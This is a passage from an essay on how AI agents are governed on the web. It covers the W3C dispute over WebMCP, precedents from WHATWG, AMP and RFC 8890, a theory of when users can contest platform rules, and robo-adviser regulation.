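*Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) quotes with approval WebKit's argument that an agent is in effect assistive technology, like a screen reader. On this view, an agent should operate a site as its user would, and the site shouldn't treat it differently. If an agent can't work out how to buy a kettle, the page's buttons and fields aren't properly described. The developer should fix those descriptions, which would also help people who use screen readers.

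WebKit also doubts that tools would be as reliable as their supporters expect. De Vries's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* quotes WebKit's point that an agent still has to interpret a tool's name and description, which are in ordinary language. The specification itself states that a tool might not do what its description claims.

*WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility* (2026) reports that a reviewer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, proposed a neutral position in June and was willing to revisit it. Mozilla has since moved closer to Google. Dominic Farolino of Google told the architecture group in August that Mozilla agreed agents needed something beyond HTML, and in October that the two companies were working on changes to win Mozilla's support. Mozilla still hadn't published its updated position when the October meetings began.

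### Better pages instead of separate tools

The critics' alternative is to improve the parts of a page that people and agents share. For the kettle shop, it might mean an order form like this:

```
<form action="/order" method="post">
  <label for="qty">Number of K200 kettles</label>
  <input id="qty" name="qty" type="number"
         min="1" max="10" value="1">
  <button type="submit">Buy now for $60 each</button>
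</form>
```

The browser stops a customer from submitting an order for sixty kettles through this form. A screen reader can announce the field's label, and an agent can read the limit from the code. A shop that relied on WebMCP might put the limit only in a tool's description, where the customer would never see it. According to W3C TAG, Marcos Cáceres, one of the reviewers, saw this in a demonstration that put minimum and maximum values in instructions to the model instead of in the HTML, where they belonged.

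The alternative, in which agents rely on the same page descriptions as screen readers, would also affect who holds power over agents. If a shop describes its Cancel button badly, both agents and people with screen readers have trouble with it, so more people have a reason to complain. If agents have separate tools, the shop can leave cancellation out of those tools without affecting people who use the page. Keeping ordinary pages in good order also makes it easier for agents to fall back on browsing them.

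WebMCP's supporters have several good replies. Yoav Weiss, who works on Shopify's WebMCP tools, pointed out that Shopify's shops already offer tools for searching store policies, managing orders and switching between product versions. HTML has no standard way to describe most of these actions, and agreeing on one for each could take years. Idan Levin argued that if HTML did describe every action's inputs, outputs and effects, it would be WebMCP in another form. Farolino added that Apple's own Siri operates Mac apps through a similar list of declared actions, even though those apps are known for their accessibility.

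Farolino also cited the Chrome trial, in which sites had registered JavaScript tools about 172 million times and annotated HTML forms about 20,000 times. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a page registers its tools again whenever it loads, so one company that adds them to thousands of shops can produce millions of registrations. Cáceres also said that JavaScript developers will use a JavaScript interface if someone gives them one.

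Descriptions written for agents can make a page worse for people who use screen readers. Matthew Atkinson said that some developers were already putting text meant for agents into ARIA attributes, the labels that screen readers use. A blind customer might then have to listen to instructions for a shopping agent. KIberblick's *W3C will Regeln für KI-Agenten im Web* (2026) reports that W3C's strategy team wants developers not to use ARIA this way.

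Shops could fix their forms and also add tools for tasks that don't fit a form. Some reviewers therefore asked WebMCP's developers to finish the version based on HTML forms before shipping the JavaScript one. That order seems sensible, since a developer who already has JavaScript tools will have less reason to improve the page.

### The October meetings

The architecture group reviewed WebMCP for months without reaching a decision. Its members had ties to the companies in the dispute. Cáceres, who opened the review in June, had contributed to WebKit's position, and Jeffrey Yasskin works for Google. In September Christian Liebel, who liked the proposal, suggested reporting that the group had no consensus. Hadley Beeman thought agents would come to the web whatever the group said, so it should use its influence while it could. Cáceres answered that the arrival of agents didn't make WebMCP inevitable.

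They also had trouble choosing a label for the result. "Satisfied with concerns" was available, but members remembered an earlier case in which developers had ignored everything after the first word. On October 9, Farolino asked the group to wait for Mozilla's position and for W3C's annual meetings in Dublin. Some members thought an early review would be more useful without the delay.

On October 26, the first day of those meetings, the group published an interim comment, which it said was not a resolution. Besides the concerns about security and about pages that people can't use, the group asked whether there was time to rename WebMCP to something like "Tools", because the name suggests a closer relationship with MCP than exists. It noted that small models might not understand the language of a tool's description. Some members also worried about relying on JSON Schema, the format for a tool's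 inputs, because W3C has no relationship with the body that maintains it.

The meetings produced more agreement on where to discuss agents than on WebMCP itself. *Reflections from TPAC 2026* (De Vries, 2026) reports "broad consensus" on forming an Agentic Web Working Group. W3C's strategy team had prepared for this with a discussion paper, *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* (Le Hegaret, 2026), which proposes pairing requirements for agents with requirements for users. According to KIberblick, the team also wants agents to get approval before sensitive actions.

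Before the new group can write a standard, W3C has to agree on its charter, which sets out what it may work on. Companies are already adopting WebMCP. Weiss (2026), in *Why WebMCP matters*, reports that Shopify has shipped its tools and that Cloudflare has joined OpenAI in supporting the feature. Weiss works on it because a user who shares a browser with an agent can take over at any point. Le Hegaret also values the browser as a place for a person to step in, and thinks MCP servers are unlikely ever to be as common as websites.

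### How browser makers took over HTML

W3C has lost control of a standard to browser makers before. At a W3C workshop in 2004, Mozilla and Opera proposed extending HTML so that developers could build applications with it. Participants voted 14 to 8 against the idea. W3C was instead working on XHTML 2, a stricter language incompatible with existing pages. Within days, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera announced their own group, the WHATWG.

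Browsers implemented the WHATWG's work, and W3C adopted it as a starting point in 2007. W3C gave up on XHTML 2 in 2009. The two bodies then published competing versions of HTML until 2019, when W3C agreed to leave the standard to the WHATWG. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla make up the WHATWG's steering group.

The browser makers were probably right about the technology. Old pages kept working, and HTML gained features such as built-in video. Anyone can still comment publicly on a proposed change. But a new feature generally needs support from at least two browser makers and no strong objection from another, so a company with a browser engine has far more power than a shop or a disability group.

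WebMCP would probably fail that test now because WebKit objects, but neither W3C nor the WHATWG can stop Google from shipping a feature that isn't a standard. If enough shops came to depend on WebMCP, Apple would face much the same choice W3C faced in 2007, between adopting other people's work and being left behind. For now, Apple's refusal partly protects fallback browsing, since a shop that wants customers who use Safari has to keep a page that works without WebMCP.

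### AMP after it joined a foundation

Google's AMP is a useful precedent for MCP because it also moved from one company to a foundation. Google introduced AMP in 2015 as a restricted form of HTML that made pages load quickly on phones. From 2016, a news article had to use AMP to appear in the "Top stories" carousel in Google's mobile search. Many publishers adopted AMP, whatever they thought of the format, because they needed visitors from Google.

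After developers criticized this arrangement in an open letter in 2018, Google gave AMP a technical steering committee and an advisory committee with outside members. AMP joined the OpenJS Foundation in 2019. Neither change gave the committees any authority over Google's search results. Jeremy Keith, a web developer on the advisory committee, resigned in 2021 after concluding that AMP was still a Google product.

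Google dropped the AMP requirement for "Top stories" in 2021, and several publishers then abandoned the format. By then, Google was facing antitrust lawsuits, including one in which a group of US states complained about AMP. Public criticism and legal pressure may have influenced the decision, but Google still had the power to decide.

Unlike AMP, MCP has been adopted by several competing companies, and no single company can make it a condition of being found. But the foundation controls only the protocol. OpenAI and Anthropic still decide which MCP servers appear in their directories and in what order. If ChatGPT began to favor shops with MCP servers, a neutral foundation could do no more about it than AMP's committees could about Google Search.

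### Putting users first

Standards bodies have principles for deciding whose interests come first. Mark Nottingham wrote RFC 8890, *The Internet is for End Users*, for the Internet Architecture Board in 2020. It directs the IETF to favor end users when their interests conflict with those of others. W3C's design principles rank users first, followed by website authors, browser makers, and the people who write specifications. Yasskin and Capadisli (2026) cite the RFC in *User Agents*, a note on what software owes the person it acts for. They say that collective discussions establish these duties and that standards embody them, which makes it important who takes part.

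The WebMCP dispute shows that such a principle settles little by itself. In the August meeting, Lola Odelola reminded WebMCP's supporters that users come before authors. Sarah Drasner answered that keeping users safe was her only interest. Both sides accepted the ranking but disagreed about what would be good for users. RFC 8890 advises the IETF to consult the communities its work affects, but it doesn't give those communities a vote or a right of appeal.

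Nottingham's RFC 9518, the source of the definition of centralization used for the four powers, argues that standards can achieve only a limited amount. Nobody has to adopt a standard, and an open one doesn't guarantee a competitive market, as email shows. But standards can make it easier to switch suppliers and limit what an intermediary can see or change.

MCP only partly does the first of these. A kettle shop's server can work with any company's agent, so the shop isn't tied to one provider. But a user who changes agents may have to reconnect every account and set every spending limit again. A standard format for exporting those settings would reduce lock-in, and the foundation could develop one without deciding which agents are trustworthy.

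The number of bodies involved is also a practical obstacle to representing users. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds less duplication between W3C and the IETF than one might expect, but also lists the OpenID Foundation, ISO, IEEE and several others at work on parts of the problem. Unlike Google, which can send engineers to all of them, a consumer group with one technical specialist has to choose among them.

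### Three conditions for challenging the rules

Gamba and colleagues have a theory about when users can do more than comment. They argue that organized groups can keep contesting a technology's rules only under three conditions:

- **Public observability:** outsiders can learn what they need to know without the platform's cooperation.
- **Independent infrastructure:** they can put that knowledge to use through systems the platform doesn't control.
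- **A formal channel for challenge:** the governing body has to deal with objections from the people its decisions affect.

Early ad blockers met all three conditions. Anyone could see which ads a page loaded, browser extensions could block them, and volunteers argued in public about what to put on the shared blocking list. Anyone who lost an argument could copy the list and change it. Chrome's later redesign weakened the second condition, and email's shift to private spam filters undermined all three. Recommender systems, such as YouTube's, never met any of them, because the platforms always controlled the data, the software and the goals.

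MCP has a mixed result under the theory. Its maintainers discuss the design in public, but the foundation doesn't have to publish its decisions on budgets and membership. Anyone can run their own agent and servers, although most people use hosted agents. MCP lacks the formal channel. Gamba and colleagues also worry about how quickly its institutions formed. MCP had a foundation and a board within about 13 months, whereas the main ad-blocking list had existed for five years before an industry program began to define acceptable ads, and volunteer spam lists had existed for eight before the main industry forum appeared.

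They would give user and public-interest groups formal standing in the foundation and a way to challenge specifications for harming users. Law is unlikely to fill this gap soon. The EU's AI Act doesn't mention "agentic systems", and the technical standards for applying the Act to them aren't due until 2027.

### Robo-advisers, the regulated case

Automated financial advisers, or robo-advisers, are the only case where a strong formal channel existed from the beginning. Companies such as Betterment and Wealthfront started offering them in the US between about 2008 and 2012. A customer answers questions about income, goals and risk tolerance. Software then assigns the customer to a risk category and invests the money in a matching set of funds.

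Financial advisers already had legal duties to their clients, and robo-advisers inherited them. In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has to invite public comments on proposed rules, and people can challenge those rules in court. A customer who thinks an adviser favors its own funds can appeal to an existing duty, but someone whose shopping agent favors a partner's kettle has no equivalent duty to appeal to.

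Some results were still disappointing. Audits between about 2018 and 2020 found that some questions had no effect on a customer's risk category, and that companies could recommend very different investments for the same category. Defaults also strongly influenced investors. On one platform, investors who had previously held only shares stayed at the default of 50% shares. Some companies earned money from their own funds, or by placing customers' spare cash in accounts that paid below-market interest.

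Gamba and colleagues conclude that when a regulator opens one decision to challenge, a company can shift its discretion to a less visible decision. A robo-advice firm can ask every question the law requires and still choose defaults that benefit the firm. Similarly, an agent provider under a duty of loyalty could always recommend the best kettle on its list, but limit the list to shops that pay it.

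The SEC later proposed extending its conflict-of-interest rules to the algorithms, but withdrew the proposal in 2025 after the industry opposed it. The older duties remained in force. The formal process kept the question open but did not guarantee an outcome in customers' favor.

### Whether four cases are enough

Robo-advisers are also a difficult case for the theory. Gamba and colleagues treat the SEC's process as an example of contestation that survived, but customers had little independent infrastructure because the companies ran the software and kept its workings private. Gamba and colleagues say they would have to revise their account if contestation lasted without the material conditions. Customers can move their money or buy similar funds themselves, and researchers learned a lot by filling in the questionnaires. One could argue that this meets the first two conditions, but they would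 then be much easier to meet than the other cases suggest.

The cases also can't separate the effects of the three conditions very well. Three conditions, each either met or not, can combine in eight ways, and four cases cover only some of them. All three conditions were missing in the spam and recommender cases, so we can't tell which absence mattered most. The researchers also already knew how each case had turned out when they judged whether the conditions were met.

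The ad-blocker case provides the best evidence because it includes a comparison. Firefox could still run the same blocking lists in full after Chrome no longer could, which is good evidence that independent infrastructure affects what users can do. It is weaker evidence about whether users can change the rules, since switching to Firefox doesn't change Chrome.

AMP offers a rough test from outside the sample. Outsiders could easily see that Google's carousel required AMP, but they had no independent way to reach people who used Google Search and no formal say over its ranking. Google still dropped the requirement, but only after about five years. The change took too long to refute the claim that lost power is hard to recover, but it suggests that bad publicity and the threat of legal action can sometimes substitute for a formal channel.

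The theory is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a law about what must happen. Each condition plausibly makes it easier to challenge a bad rule, but the four cases don't show that all three are necessary or that giving users more power always leads to better rules. Gamba and colleagues acknowledge that users' interests can conflict and that some users would do harm with more capable agents.

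A right of appeal would also have drawbacks. If any group could suspend a change to MCP by claiming that it harmed users, a company could fund such a group to delay a competitor's feature, and an urgent security fix might have to wait. The foundation could avoid most of these problems by letting changes take effect during an appeal and requiring the maintainers to answer it publicly with their reasons. The consumer group could still lose its argument about confirming purchases.
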